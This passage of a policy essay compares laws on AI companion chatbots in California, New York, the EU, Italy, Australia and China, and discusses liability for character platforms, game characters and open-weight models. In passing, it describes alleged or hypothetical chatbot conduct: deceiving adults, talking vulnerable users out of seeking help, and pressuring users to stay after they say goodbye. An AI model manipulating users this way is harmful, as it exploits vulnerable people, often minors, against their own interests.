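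The case never reached a trial or an appeal that might have resolved this question. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and several other families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended the families' claims without establishing whether the chatbot had caused any of the deaths.

Companies that make general assistants now face similar claims. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults. The outcome could affect companion services too, because these laws don't depend on a definition of a companion.

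### Rules in other countries

Italy acted against Replika under ordinary privacy law. Its data protection authority blocked the app from processing Italian users' data in February 2023, citing risks to minors. In April 2025, it fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million for processing people's data without a proper legal basis and for inadequate age checks, among other failings. It opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. Privacy law protects adults as well as children, and the authority could apply it without proving that the app made people dependent.

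The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, including ones that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a character that talks a vulnerable user out of seeking help, but probably not one that briefly delays a goodbye. Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

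Australia's online safety codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. They require services to keep minors from accessing sexual content or material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating, using age assurance where necessary. Unlike New York's law, the codes target harmful content more than a chatbot's friendliness.

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companions, and a human to take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide. It also proposed that companies watch for emotional dependence in adults, which American laws largely do not address.

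### Four cases

| Case | California's SB 243 and SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app, such as Replika | Covered | Covered |
| Character platform, such as JanitorAI | Covered | Covered |
| Character in a video game | Exempt if it can discuss only the game | Covered if generative AI writes its replies |
| Open-weight model run at home | Probably nobody is the operator | Probably nobody is the operator |

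It is easy to tell who is legally responsible for a companion app, because one company supplies the character and the model. On a character platform, an amateur may have written the character card. SB 243 puts its duties on whoever makes the *platform* available, clearly the company. SB 1119 instead refers to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available. The duties only make sense for the company, since a card's author can't check ages or preserve chats, but someone could stretch the wording to include the author.

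California and New York treat AI game characters differently. Suppose an AI innkeeper tells a 15-year-old player that she misses her late husband. In California, she is exempt if she can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, sex or the player's day. In New York, the studio may be breaking the law because she is a fictional human with emotions. The same line wouldn't raise this problem if a human had written it in advance.

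These laws are hardest to apply to a model run at home. The developer supplies only the weights, and SillyTavern supplies only the chat window. The user combines them but isn't providing a service to anyone else. A father who set up a character for his daughter could fit the literal wording of someone who "makes a companion chatbot available", but lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant to cover him.

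New York's January draft would have made developers responsible if they "directly or indirectly" created a chatbot. The final law applies only to operators, so it probably covers a company that runs a model's weights behind its own chat service, but not one that only publishes the weights.

Developers could still face ordinary injury claims. In the Garcia case, Conway let the family pursue the theory that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. Plaintiffs might someday make the same argument against the developer of an open-weight model, but it would be harder to win if someone had removed the model's safety training before the harm occurred. In the European Union, updated product liability rules will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, with an exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Home users remain legally responsible for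 their own conduct, such as using a model's output to harass a neighbour.

### A duty of care, or age checks and bans

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm it can foresee, but does not list every step. This flexibility is useful for companions because their behaviour changes with each new model. If characters started sending tearful voice messages to users who left, a duty of care could cover the practice even if no legislature had anticipated it. The duty could also protect adults at risk, if lawmakers extended it to them. Courts could compare a company with its competitors. A service that seldom referred suicidal users to help would struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable, because general assistants nearly always refer such users.

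The main objection is that nobody knows exactly what counts as reasonable until a court decides. A cautious company might remove tragic stories altogether, because it could be sued over a death but not for making its fiction less interesting. Earlier versions of SB 1119 included a duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors and allowed punitive damages, but lawmakers removed both (CalMatters, 2026).

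Specific bans are more predictable, but how well they work depends on their wording. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's bill as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with children. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would also cover homework tutors and coding assistants. The exceptions in the final version help tools that can't discuss other subjects, but a tutor that can also chat about football may not qualify.

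Laws that protect only minors require a way to identify them, so adults have to prove their age and give up some privacy. American courts have become more willing to accept this. The Supreme Court allowed age checks for pornography sites in 2025, and a federal appeals court sided with Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media in June 2026, as Masnick and Gellis report with dismay in *netchoice*. Erotic roleplay sites closely resemble pornography sites, but age checks for adults are much harder to justify when a chatbot is used for ordinary conversation, such as discussing a film.

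A duty of care limited to serious, foreseeable harm seems better than New York's broad bans, particularly for users in crisis. Lawmakers could add a few precise bans, such as on sexual roleplay with minors and on pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye, while still allowing harmless roleplay, such as a teenager solving a murder mystery with a fictional detective. They would also need to fund regulators well enough to test the services, because families usually learn what a character wrote only after something has gone wrong.
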